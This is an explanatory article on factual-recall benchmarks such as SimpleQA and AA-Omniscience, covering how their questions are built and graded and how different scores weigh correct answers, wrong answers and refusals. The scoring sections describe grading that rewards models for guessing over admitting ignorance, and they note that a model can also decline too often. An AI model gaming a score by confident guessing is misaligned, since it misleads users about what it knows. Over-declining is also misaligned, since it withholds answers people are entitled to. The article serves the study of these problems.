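# Factual-recall benchmarks for language models: what they measure and whether they track usefulness

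## What a closed-book factual test is

A closed-book factual test measures how many facts a language model can produce from memory. The model gets a short question, without documents, web search or other tools. A tester compares each reply with a reference answer and counts the right answers, the wrong answers and the questions the model declined to answer. The best-known tests are SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in October 2024, and AA-Omniscience, which the AI-testing company Artificial Analysis released in November 2025. Their questions are deliberately obscure, and people in the industry disagree about whether being able to answer them makes a model more useful.

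*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses one of its benchmark questions to illustrate four possible outcomes. The question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke (the total heat that a given weight of this steelmaking fuel gives off when it burns), in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8. A model that replies "24.8" is correct. "25" is partly correct, since it is accurate but lacks the decimal place. "28.0 million Btu per short ton" is wrong. A model that replies that it can't be certain without checking a table has declined to answer. Before each question, the model receives an instruction to give just the answer, and to say so if it does not know, because that is better than a wrong answer.

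SimpleQA grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, with no grade for partly correct answers. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) gives the example of a question asking which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst. "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect, and so is a reply that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too, because that contradicts the correct answer even though it is hedged. Telling the user to browse the internet counts as not attempted.

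Anyone with a browser could answer the coke question in a minute or two, because the U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2016) has a table of heat contents that lists 24.800 in the column for coal coke. Jackson and colleagues want questions whose answers only an expert in the field would know, but an expert at work would normally have the table available. Much of the argument over these tests is about how much that access matters.

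### Parametric knowledge, retrieval, abstention and calibration

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Its parametric knowledge consists of the facts it can produce from those numbers alone. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) illustrates how a model acquires such a fact. The model in the paper, Google's T5, learned by filling gaps in a large body of text. In the example, one training sentence gives Franklin D. Roosevelt's birth date, January 1882, but omits part of his name, which the model has to supply. Further training then teaches the model to answer questions. When someone asks it for Roosevelt's birth date, the prompt contains only the question, so the date has to come from the weights.

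Nobody can open the model and look up the date, though. Roberts and colleagues point out that T5 distributes its knowledge across its parameters in a way they could not explain, and that its training method does not guarantee it will learn any particular fact. They also had no direct way to correct or delete a fact. Models are least likely to learn long-tail facts, which rarely appear in written sources. SimpleQA has many questions about such facts, including one that asks which U.S. television station the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* debuted on (KVOS-TV).

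Closed-book tests measure recall, which is producing a stored fact when asked, with no outside cue. A fact can be encoded, meaning that the model's weights hold it, even if a plain question fails to bring it out, so a wrong answer does not prove that the fact is missing. The difference is hard to see from outside. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) remarked in *TruthfulQA*, a test of common misconceptions, that it would be hard to decide systematically whether a model really "knows" an answer that it might give under a different prompt.

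Roberts and colleagues compared their set-up to a closed-book exam, for which a student has to memorise everything beforehand. The open-book alternative is retrieval, in which the system fetches outside text, by web search or from a document store, and the model uses it to write the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which gave the technique its usual name, combined a store of text with a model that had parametric knowledge of its own. It argued for this combination on the practical grounds that people can inspect and revise the fetched text, and can update the system's knowledge by replacing the store.

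Abstention means declining to answer or saying that you don't know. Models differ widely in how often they abstain. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the SimpleQA paper, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested two small models that knew similarly few of the answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered 8.6% of the questions correctly and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku 5.1%, so a count of correct answers alone would put GPT-4o mini slightly ahead. But GPT-4o mini declined less than 1% of the questions and got 90.5% wrong, while Claude 3 Haiku declined three quarters and got 19.6% wrong.

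A model can also easily decline too often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* includes a hallucination rate, which is wrong answers as a share of all the questions a model did not get right. On the September 2026 leaderboard, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, had the lowest rate, 1%. When it lacked the full answer, it almost never gave a wrong one. That is a strength, but the rate doesn't measure how many facts the model knows.

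To decline at the right moments, a model must be able to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is perfectly calibrated, 75% of the answers it gives with 75% confidence are correct. Wei and colleagues measured calibration in two ways. First, they asked models to state their confidence as a percentage. Higher confidence went with higher accuracy, but the models consistently overstated their confidence. Second, they asked a model the same question 100 times and found that the most frequent answers were the ones most often right. For OpenAI's o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly equalled its chance of being correct.

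A well-calibrated model may not abstain when it should. It could assign 20% confidence to a guess, be right about such guesses 20% of the time, and still present the guess as an answer. Whether it does so depends partly on its instructions and on what its developers rewarded in training.

### Two meanings of "hallucination"

The ordinary meaning of "hallucination" concerns facts about the world. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) cites Merriam-Webster's definition of a hallucination as a "plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) adds the element that matters most for closed-book tests, that the model guessed when it could have admitted its uncertainty. In SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience, then, a hallucination is a wrong answer, such as "28.0" for the heat content of coke, given when the model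 could have said that it did not know.

The other meaning of "hallucination" concerns a document that the user has supplied. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the document gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding, and the model answers 1998. The answer is true, but it is still a hallucination because it contradicts the text the model was supposed to work from. The distinction matters more if the document is a contract and the model fills in a clause from what contracts usually contain.

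A model can be good at avoiding one kind of error and bad at avoiding the other. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, ran 15 models through a suite that includes a closed-book test and a test of whether long answers stick to a supplied document. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came second on the document test, with 69.9%, but ninth on the closed-book test, with 30.7%. OpenAI's o3 came fourth on the closed-book test, with 57.1%, but second from last on the document test, with 36.2%. The tests differ in difficulty and required answer length, so the ranks are a better guide than the percentages. The reversal is still too large to be noise, since the margins of error are around two points.

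A plausible reason is that the document test rewards careful reading, which a model can do even if it has few stored facts. A large store of facts can even interfere. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) observes that when a source contradicts a well-known fact, a model that aims only to be factually right may depart from the source.

Bang and colleagues would go further and stop calling plain factual errors hallucinations. They define a hallucination as an inconsistency with either the supplied text or the model's training data, and treat being wrong about the world as a separate problem of factuality. In their example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris Games, and it names Tokyo. The answer is out of date but matches the training data, so by their definition it is not a hallucination. The distinction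 matters in practice because the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines when unsure produces fewer hallucinations without gaining any facts, whereas retrieval can supply the facts. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) likewise treats the choice of definition as shaping what a benchmark measures.

Closed-book answers are hard to check against a model's training data because outsiders seldom know what a commercial model was trained on. Cheng and colleagues partly solve this problem by limiting their closed-book questions to facts in Wikipedia, which they assume every large model has trained on. Jackson and colleagues take a simpler approach and check answers against authoritative sources.

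### From trivia quizzes to AA-Omniscience

Closed-book testing of large models took shape in 2020, when Roberts and colleagues gave T5 the questions from existing question sets without the accompanying documents. On TriviaQA, a collection from quiz-league websites, the score rose from 29.1% with 220 million parameters to 50.1% with 11 billion. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 reached 71.2% later that year with a few worked examples in the prompt and no training on the question set. Its score also rose smoothly with model size. TruthfulQA, in 2021, tested a different weakness with 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best model that Lin and colleagues tested was truthful on 58% of them, against 94% for a human, with "No comment" counted as truthful. The largest models were generally the least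 truthful, as one would expect if they had learned the misconceptions along with the facts. By 2025, Bang and colleagues judged TruthfulQA saturated because its questions had entered training data, and they found errors in its reference answers. The trivia sets had also become too easy, and OpenAI built SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to be hard for its own models. The best of the eight models in the paper, o1-preview, got 42.7% right. AA-Omniscience followed in November 2025 with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and only three of the 36 models tested gave more correct answers than wrong ones. Models have since improved a good deal. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from the October 2026 version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, on which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy (correct answers as a share of all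 questions), at 68%.

### What "useful" means, and three views of it

Jackson and colleagues present their main score as a guide to how useful a model is in practice. Testing that claim requires a definition of usefulness that doesn't assume the answer. The natural one is success on tasks that people want done, with the tools they would normally have. Someone who asks a model for an energy estimate wants the right figure for coke in the spreadsheet. Whether the figure came from the model's weights or from a government table matters to them only if one route is slower, more expensive or more prone to error.

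Some existing tests come close to this definition. In Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA, models work on tasks from 44 occupations with web browsing and a command line, and judges compare the results in pairs without knowing which model produced which. Another test, Harvey LAB-AA, sets legal work and gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if the rest is good. It checks the document against the case's source documents, so it penalizes the second kind of hallucination. Closed-book tests are very different from both. Wei and colleagues leave open even whether models that are accurate on short questions are also accurate in long answers with many facts.

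There are three main views on how much closed-book scores matter. One is that memorised knowledge itself makes a model useful. Artificial Analysis' launch article, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues that a model without it makes false assumptions and does not know what to search for. Another is that search and reasoning matter more, so a model could do with far fewer stored facts if it thinks well and can look things up. This idea is associated with the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's phrase "cognitive core". The third view, which Kalai and colleagues argue for most strongly, is that admitting ignorance matters most, and that the usual way of grading tests teaches models to guess instead. These views can be combined. Jackson and colleagues, for example, defend the value of stored knowledge and also deduct marks for every wrong answer.

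## How the questions are written, filtered and graded

### SimpleQA

OpenAI hired people, whom it calls AI trainers, to browse the web and write SimpleQA's questions. Each question needed a single indisputable answer. Wei and colleagues explain that "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" is too ambiguous because "Chicago" and "the law firm Sidley & Austin" are both right, so the trainer has to ask for the city or the company. Answers also had to stay the same over time. A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* needs a season number, since a later season may change the answer, and trainers could not meet this requirement by adding "as of 2023". They had to link to a web page that supported the answer. The answer also had to be available by the end of 2023, so that a model whose training data stopped then would not be at a disadvantage.

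To make each question hard for OpenAI's own models, the trainer writing it graded four answers from those models and had to write a different question if none was incorrect. This filter was fairly loose, since a question could pass with three right answers out of four. For most of the work, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of these versions with the weaker GPT-3.5, which let in slightly easier questions and made the test more informative about small models.

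A second trainer then answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers had found sources on at least two websites. The second trainer could also reject a question if its answer was disputable or could change.

To estimate how many faulty questions remained, OpenAI had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the finished questions. The automatic grader marked 56 answers wrong, and Wei and colleagues reviewed all 56 by hand. The grader was mistaken in 15 cases and the trainer in 13, for example by giving only a year when the question asked for the month as well. In the other 28 cases, the question was at fault. Some questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without specifying driving or flying. For others, reputable sources gave different answers, as History.com and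 Wikipedia do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Wei and colleagues concluded that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty.

That estimate is probably a little low, because the check can only catch an error if the third trainer disagrees with the first two. If all three read the same mistaken web page, they will give the same wrong answer. Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the 4,326 questions, so the trainers must often have read the same articles.

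A model, in this case a version of ChatGPT, grades each reply against the reference answer, assigning one of the three labels. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies, 100 for each label, and disagreed with the label on two. They did not study the grader's performance more formally.

### SimpleQA Verified

SimpleQA soon became a standard test. *SimpleQA Verified*, by Haas, Yona and colleagues at Google (2025), reports that 119 SimpleQA questions ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Others repeatedly ask about *South Park* episodes or the codes of Indian transport offices. Haas and colleagues suspect that individual trainers wrote these batches because OpenAI's incentives encouraged it. They also found wrong reference answers, links to irrelevant pages (including one to an NFT), and a tilt towards science and technology. A third of the answers were dates, so a model that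 was bad at dates would look worse at facts in general.

The repaired version has 1,000 questions. The table lists the repair steps in order, with the F1 score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro after each one. F1 combines the share of all questions the model got right with the share it got right among those it attempted.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro's score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
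| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meanings | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Respect websites' limits on AI training | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance answer types and topics | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove or correct disputed answers (not numbers) | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Remove disputed numbers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range of numbers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
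| Remove the easiest questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

To find near-duplicates, Haas and colleagues first had a model turn each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They treated two questions as too similar if their lists had a similarity above 0.77, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. Then they compared the wording and reviewed by hand the pairs that shared many words. Next, they removed 809 questions whose source websites tell AI companies not to train on their pages. An obscure fact may appear on very few other sites, so a model from a company that respects such requests might never have seen it.

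To find disputed answers, Haas and colleagues used several models with web search to look for sources that contradicted the reference answers. They dropped questions with more than one defensible answer and corrected others where they could. They also dropped numerical questions whose sources fell outside a 5% margin, and gave the grader an explicit range to accept for the rest. For example, SimpleQA's reference answer for the number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 is 2,111,578. Under the old rules, a model that answered 2,111,532 was marked wrong for being off by 46. The new rules allow about 5% either way for very large numbers and about 1% for medium-sized ones, but small counts still have to be exact.

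Removing duplicates and rebalancing the topics hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's score in the table. Cleaning up the reference answers and accepting ranges raised it from 54.0 to 58.4, so bad answers and overly strict grading had lowered the score by more than four points. Haas and colleagues then removed 73 of the easier questions to make the test harder again, and the score fell to 55.6. This is close to the original score, but the two aren't directly comparable because the questions and grading had changed.

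At least one wrong reference answer remained after all this. One of the sample questions that Haas and colleagues print asks for the latitude of Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi. The reference answer, 33.7738 with a narrow range around it, is the city's longitude. Lilongwe lies about 14 degrees south of the equator, so a model that gives the correct latitude is marked wrong.

Haas and colleagues also revised the grader's instructions. To find its weak spots, they had it grade each reply ten times with high randomness, then read the replies whose grades varied most. It had trouble with correct answers that included extra information, approximate numbers, and replies that politely avoided the question. For example, when asked how many years a character in the series *Severance* worked in his department, a model replied that the show doesn't give a precise number but that he had clearly been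 there a long time, which could count as a wrong answer or a refusal. The new instructions include more examples of such evasions and count them as not attempted. They also tell the grader to ignore anything beyond the direct answer. A reply that lists several candidates without choosing one counts as not attempted, so a model can't score by listing guesses.

The 13 models that Haas and colleagues tested had nearly the same average score on the old and new question sets. Four models' scores changed by more than chance would explain. OpenAI's o4-mini gained 2.9 points, while GPT-4o lost 3.5, Claude Opus 4 lost 4.0 and Claude Sonnet 4 lost 4.4. The losses may be due to how Haas and colleagues picked the hard questions.

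### AA-Omniscience

Human trainers are slow and expensive, and they favour some subjects over others. For AA-Omniscience, Jackson and colleagues instead used an automated system and chose the subjects in advance. The six domains are business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined domain for science, engineering and mathematics. Together they accounted for 44% of U.S. wages in 2024. Jackson and colleagues chose them because people in these fields already use language models a lot and need precise facts. The domains are divided into 42 topics and, according to the launch article, 89 sub-topics such as taxation and Python data libraries.

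The facts come from first-party documentation and other well-recognised publications, in their latest versions where possible. This is the biggest difference from SimpleQA, where a trainer could use any page that supported the answer, and 410 questions drew on the fan site Fandom. Jackson and colleagues favour recent facts, but fewer than 2% of the questions depend on information first published in 2025, so a model with slightly older training data is at only a slight disadvantage.

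An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 writes questions from the source texts, then filters and revises the questions. People review and validate the results. Each fact comes from the source texts, so the agent doesn't have to rely on what GPT-5 learned in training. A question must have one short, exact answer and include all the context needed to find it. It must also test knowledge of the subject rather than of a particular document, except in fields such as law, where knowing the text of a provision is part of knowing the subject.

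Jackson and colleagues give four examples of what the agent does with drafts that break these rules. One draft asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law, the limit on which losses someone who breaks a contract must pay for. Many cases have, so the agent narrowed the question to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. Another draft asked what error appears "in the example of super.prop", which makes sense only to someone looking at the same page of documentation. The agent changed it to ask which type of JavaScript error results from using the delete operator on super.prop, which any expert in the language could answer. The agent threw out the other two drafts. One asked how much copper the Bingham Canyon mine would produce at full capacity if copper cost 70 cents a pound, and was too ambiguous to fix. The other asked when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified,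 which is a fact about the document rather than about Python.

The agent also tests each question on models from many AI companies. Jackson and colleagues use the results to keep the set difficult, but they don't give a cut-off like SimpleQA's one wrong answer in four.

The test prompt gives the model each question's topic and category. It also invites the model to decline if it doesn't know the answer or needs more context or tools.

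The original grader was a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Jackson and colleagues compared it with three other models, including GPT-5, and chose it because it agreed best with human graders. It uses four labels. The label for partly correct answers applies to answers with too much detail as well as too little. If the reference answer for a company's profit is 28 million dollars, "28.1 million" is only partly correct. Version numbers have to match exactly, so "1.5" is wrong if the answer is NumPy 1.5.0. If a model says it doesn't know who invented a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet, the grader marks the question as not attempted, even though Ginet is the right answer.

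The grader's instructions are inconsistent about numbers. They count "100.2 million" as fully correct when the reference answer is 100 million, which seems to conflict with the ruling on 28.1. They also accept "1.75" for a person's height when the reference answer is 1.73 metres, despite a rule that numbers must be correct to the last significant figure. Haas and colleagues had dropped that rule two months earlier, and their version of the height example accepts only 1.72 to 1.74. Such borderline cases are probably rare, but many AA-Omniscience questions ask for exact numbers, and it is unclear which example a grader should follow.

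### Version 1.1

Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 1.1 on October 27. According to the company's description of its methods, the new version has the same number of topics but 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published with the first version. It also added new questions and revised others that were ambiguous or had errors.

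The grader has also changed since the 2025 paper, though the latest change came before version 1.1. On August 6, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced Gemini 3 Flash Preview, the grader by then, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which it said agreed strongly with human judgment.

Artificial Analysis warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Models' net scores (the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong) fell by 2 points on average, but the median drop was only 0.6, so most models' scores changed little and some must have fallen much more. Removing easy questions is one cause. Removing published questions could be another, if some models had trained on them, but the averages can't separate the two effects. A gap of a point or two between one model's old score and another's new score therefore means little, but larger gaps are informative. The best net score at launch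 in November 2025 was 4.8, and the current leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, has 54 on Artificial Analysis' page for version 1.1. The new question set is slightly harder for most models, so it cannot explain a rise of that size.

Artificial Analysis has published a new sample of questions and kept the rest private. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions have a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of 0.2 points, so outsiders can use the public questions to get a good estimate of a model's full score.

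The correlation is weaker evidence that no model has seen the private questions, because Artificial Analysis adjusted the public sample so that its results would match those of the private set. It also measured the correlation when it released the questions, before developers could have trained on the new public sample. The correlation will be more useful later, as a baseline. If a future model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably trained on the public ones.

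### Hard for which models?

All three tests favour questions that models got wrong, which lowers the scores of the models used for filtering and probably those of close relatives with similar training. Suppose two models can each answer 80% of the questions in a large pool correctly, but not the same 80%. If a tester keeps only the questions the first model missed, that model will score close to zero. The second will score much higher, although both did equally well on the full pool. Real filters are milder and usually involve several models, but they bias scores in the same direction.

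Wei and colleagues looked for this bias in SimpleQA by testing Anthropic's Claude models, which had no part in the filtering. If the questions were hard only for GPT-4, Claude should have found them easy, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and GPT-4o got 38.2%. That rules out a large bias but not a modest one, because Claude declined 35% of the questions and GPT-4o only 1%. On the questions they attempted, Claude was right 44.5% of the time and GPT-4o 38.0%. But a model that skips questions it is unsure about should do better on the rest, so these figures don't show whether there is a modest bias.

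SimpleQA Verified offers a better test of whether filtering questions against particular models biases the scores. To choose among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all missed. They later removed questions that all three had answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower than on the original SimpleQA, and the only two models that lost more were successors to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A filtering bias would produce drops like these, but they don't prove one, because the mix of topics and the reference answers also changed, and Google's newer Flash models lost too little to distinguish from chance. Still, a bias of three or four points is enough to reorder models with similar scores.

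Haas and colleagues defend the filter by arguing that developers need room for scores to improve. If every leading model passes a test, developers can't use it to tell which one is better. That is a good reason to filter, but it leaves the percentage without a fixed meaning. A score of 40% means that the model correctly answered 40% of a set of questions chosen partly because earlier models failed to answer them correctly. Artificial Analysis repeats the process with the models of 2026 when it removes saturated questions.

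Filtering also favours obscure facts. Professionals write constantly about the facts they use every day, so models learn them, and the filter removes questions about them as too easy. The remaining questions include ones like an example in the instructions for AA-Omniscience's grader, which asks for the county of a 79-acre farm in a 1963 Arkansas Supreme Court case. Few lawyers would know this without looking it up. Jackson and colleagues reply that easy knowledge is not worth testing, and that their questions come from economically important fields rather than trivia. The choice of fields does help, since a question about JavaScript errors is closer to someone's job than one about *South Park*. But how hard a fact is for models depends largely on how rarely people write about it, which is a poor guide to how often someone needs it. A model that gets 40% on AA-Omniscience could still be right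 about nearly all the facts that come up in an ordinary week of legal or medical work.

### Wrong reference answers

Faulty questions lower the highest score a model can get. If 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty, a model that knew every fact would score about 97%, plus any points it gained by luck. This kind of limit hardly matters for AA-Omniscience now because even the best models are far from a perfect score.

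Difficulty filtering raises the share of questions with wrong reference answers. A model that answers such a question correctly is marked wrong, so the question looks hard and passes the filter. Suppose 30 of 1,000 draft questions have wrong reference answers, and a model gets 60% of the other 970 right. Keeping only the questions it missed leaves 388 good ones and nearly all of the 30 bad ones, so the share of bad questions rises from 3% to about 7%. With a stricter filter, even more of the model's apparent mistakes are errors in the answer key.

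This may be part of why Haas and colleagues found more problems than Wei and colleagues did. Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the 1,218 questions left after most of their filtering, or 12%, because the questions were ambiguous or the sources conflicted. They also applied a stricter standard, dropping questions on which any serious source disagreed, so the 3% and 12% figures don't measure the same thing.

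Wei and colleagues published their estimate of the error rate and accepted the remaining errors. Haas and colleagues checked each answer but then filtered for difficulty again, which makes any errors they missed more likely to remain. Artificial Analysis revised faulty questions in version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience, but Jackson and colleagues gave no error rate for the original, so it's unclear how many questions needed fixing.

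### One model family and one language

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write, filter and revise every question could favour OpenAI's models, if the wording suits them better. They propose using several companies' models in a future version. The results at launch don't suggest a large advantage. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, and xAI's Grok 4 tied with GPT-5 for the highest accuracy, at 39%. These results wouldn't reveal a small advantage, because nobody knows how the models would have ranked on questions from a different writer.

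The current grader, Luna, is also an OpenAI model, so the same question arises about grading. The August update provides a little more evidence here. It also changed the graders of two other tests in Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a combined measure of ability, and most models moved by less than a point on the index. The largest gain, 2.7 points, went to Meta's Muse Spark 1.2. If Luna were noticeably lenient towards OpenAI models, one of them would be expected to gain the most.

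AA-Omniscience also has limited coverage, as all its questions are in English and many of its sources come from the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues accept that results may not carry over to work in other languages, and suggest adding more countries and languages later. A model's answer to a question about U.S. tax rules is weak evidence of how well it knows Brazilian ones. Version 1.1 is still part of an English-language index, and Artificial Analysis tests other languages separately. Other researchers have partly filled this gap for SimpleQA with *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024), which applies the short-answer format to questions in Chinese.

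### Public and private questions

OpenAI released all of SimpleQA's questions and answers, and Google did the same with SimpleQA Verified. Anyone can run these tests, but the answers can also end up in training data, intentionally or not, which is called contamination. A contaminated model may have learned the answer to a test question without knowing more about the world, so a high score no longer shows that it would do well on similar questions it hasn't seen.

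Jackson and colleagues published only 10% of the original AA-Omniscience because, they warned, training on a large part of the set could quickly make it useless. Artificial Analysis dropped those 600 questions from version 1.1, which removes the most obvious way to inflate a score. The remaining questions aren't completely private, since testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers means sending the questions there, though without the answers.

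Keeping questions private also makes mistakes harder to find. Haas and colleagues could count the Colombian municipalities and correct the visitor numbers because OpenAI had published the full benchmark. Outsiders can also check AA-Omniscience's public sample, but they have to trust Artificial Analysis to find errors in the rest.

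## How correct answers, guesses and refusals are scored

The grader's labels give four counts: correct answers (c), partly correct answers (p), incorrect answers (i) and abstentions (a). SimpleQA has no label for partly correct answers, so its p is always zero. All the published scores combine these counts, but different scores can rank the same models quite differently.

### The formulas

A wrong answer and an admission of ignorance both add nothing to accuracy, so a model can only gain by guessing.

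Wei and colleagues pair accuracy with a measure they call "correct given attempted", which leaves out the questions a model declined. But a model could score 100% on this measure by answering one question correctly and declining the rest. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of the two measures, an average that stays closer to the lower number. A model that answers everything and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%. A model that gets 80% of its attempted questions right can reach about the same F-score while answering only 19% of all questions correctly.

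Jackson and colleagues use a net score instead. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one point, and partly correct answers and abstentions score zero. The net score ranges from −100 to 100. They also report the hallucination rate.

Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. Model A gets 60 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer 20. Model B gets 20 right and 20 wrong, and declines to answer 60.

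| Measure | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 60% | 20% |
| Correct given attempted | c / (c + i) | 75% | 50% |
| F-score | 2c / (2c + 2i + a) | 67% | 29% |
| Net score | 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | 40 | 0 |
| Hallucination rate | i / (p + i + a) | 50% | 25% |
| Share of given answers that are wrong | i / (c + i) | 25% | 50% |

Both models made 20 errors. A's hallucination rate is twice B's, yet an answer from B is twice as likely to be wrong, because the two measures use different denominators. The hallucination rate divides errors by the number of questions the model didn't answer correctly, which is 40 for A and 80 for B. It describes what a model does when it doesn't have the answer. The last row of the table is more useful for deciding whether to trust an answer the model has given.

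Partly correct answers add nothing to accuracy or to the net score, but they lower the hallucination rate because they enlarge the denominator without counting as errors. The wording of a reply can also change its grade. In one example from the instructions for SimpleQA's grader, the question is what Barack Obama's children are named. The reply "Malia" counts as incorrect, but a reply that names Malia as one of two children and expresses uncertainty about the other counts as not attempted, even though both replies may reflect the same knowledge.

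### Reading the hallucination rate

An advantage of the hallucination rate is that easy questions don't affect it. If the tester added 100 questions that both models got right, A's net score would rise from 40 to 70 and B's from 0 to 50, but their hallucination rates would stay at 50% and 25%. The rate measures only how a model behaves when it lacks the answer, whereas accuracy and the net score depend heavily on how hard the questions are.

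The drawback is that each model's rate is based on a different set of questions. As a model's accuracy rises, its rate depends on fewer and harder questions. A model that got 99 questions right and one wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

This already affects comparisons between leading models. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with its predecessor, Fable 5, on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%, while the hallucination rate rose from 63.6% to 72.6%. Multiplying each hallucination rate by the share of questions the model didn't answer correctly shows that wrong answers rose only from about 22.0% to 23.8% of all questions. More than a third of the nine-point rise in the hallucination rate comes from the smaller denominator, since Fable 5.1 missed fewer questions. If it had given the same number of wrong answers as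 Fable 5, its rate would still have risen to about 67%.

Right answers and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 points, so the net score stayed level.

### The break-even rule

Whether a model should answer or decline depends on how much a wrong answer costs. Say that a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer costs k points and declining earns nothing. If the model's best answer has a probability q of being right, answering earns on average

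q − k(1 − q)

points. This is more than zero when q is greater than k / (1 + k), so that is the confidence a model needs before it should answer.

With the net score, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If k is 0.5, the threshold falls to 33%. If a model answers ten questions with 40% confidence in each and gets four right and six wrong, it loses two points overall when k is 1 and gains one when k is 0.5. Accuracy sets k to 0, so the model should answer however unsure it is. Kalai and colleagues' theory that ordinary scoring teaches models to guess starts from this fact.

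Partly correct answers count as zero in the net score, so a model should answer whenever it is more likely to be fully right than wrong. If it has a 40% chance of being fully right, a 30% chance of being partly right and a 30% chance of being wrong, answering raises its expected score, even though its confidence is below 50%.

A model needs good calibration to follow the rule. If it assigns 60% confidence to guesses that are right 40% of the time, it will answer when it should decline, and lose a fifth of a point per guess on average. It also needs to be given the size of the penalty. The AA-Omniscience prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, but not how much better. One model might answer only when it is 90% confident, while another might answer at 30%, so some of the difference between models' net scores may come from how they interpret that instruction.

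### Why the F-score rewards guessing

The F-score has a loophole, despite appearing to balance knowledge and caution. Wei and colleagues show that a model always improves its expected F-score by answering when it is more than 50% sure, a problem Adam Kalai pointed out to OpenAI.

The true threshold is usually much lower. A guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score, so a model with an F-score of 40% gains on average from any guess with a better than 20% chance. This is because answering a question instead of declining it adds one to the denominator of the F-score, 2c + 2i + a, whether the answer is right or wrong, while a right answer also adds two to the numerator, 2c.

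Suppose Model B had guessed on ten of the questions it declined, getting two right and eight wrong. Its F-score would have risen slightly, from 28.6% to 29.3%, but its net score would have fallen from 0 to −6.

The loophole affected the original SimpleQA results. OpenAI's GPT-4o had a higher F-score than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 38.4 to 35.0. But GPT-4o answered almost everything, and 60.8% of its replies were wrong, compared with 36.1% of Claude's. Net scores calculated from the same results put Claude ahead, at −7.2 to GPT-4o's −22.6.

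Two smaller OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and o1-mini, also differed in how much they guessed. Each got between 8% and 9% of the questions right, but o1-mini declined 28.5% of them and GPT-4o mini almost none. OpenAI suggested that reasoning before answering may help o1-mini recognise questions it can't answer. The two models' F-scores are close, at 8.6 for GPT-4o mini and 9.4 for o1-mini, but their net scores would be about −82 and −55.

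Wei and colleagues recognised the problem and said that a score with a fixed penalty for wrong answers would avoid it. They didn't adopt one as SimpleQA's main score, and noted that the size of the penalty would be somewhat arbitrary. With a penalty of 9, the example they gave, a model scores above zero only if more than 90% of its attempted answers are right. The best of the eight models they tested, o1-preview, was right on 47% of the questions it attempted.

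### The model that declines everything

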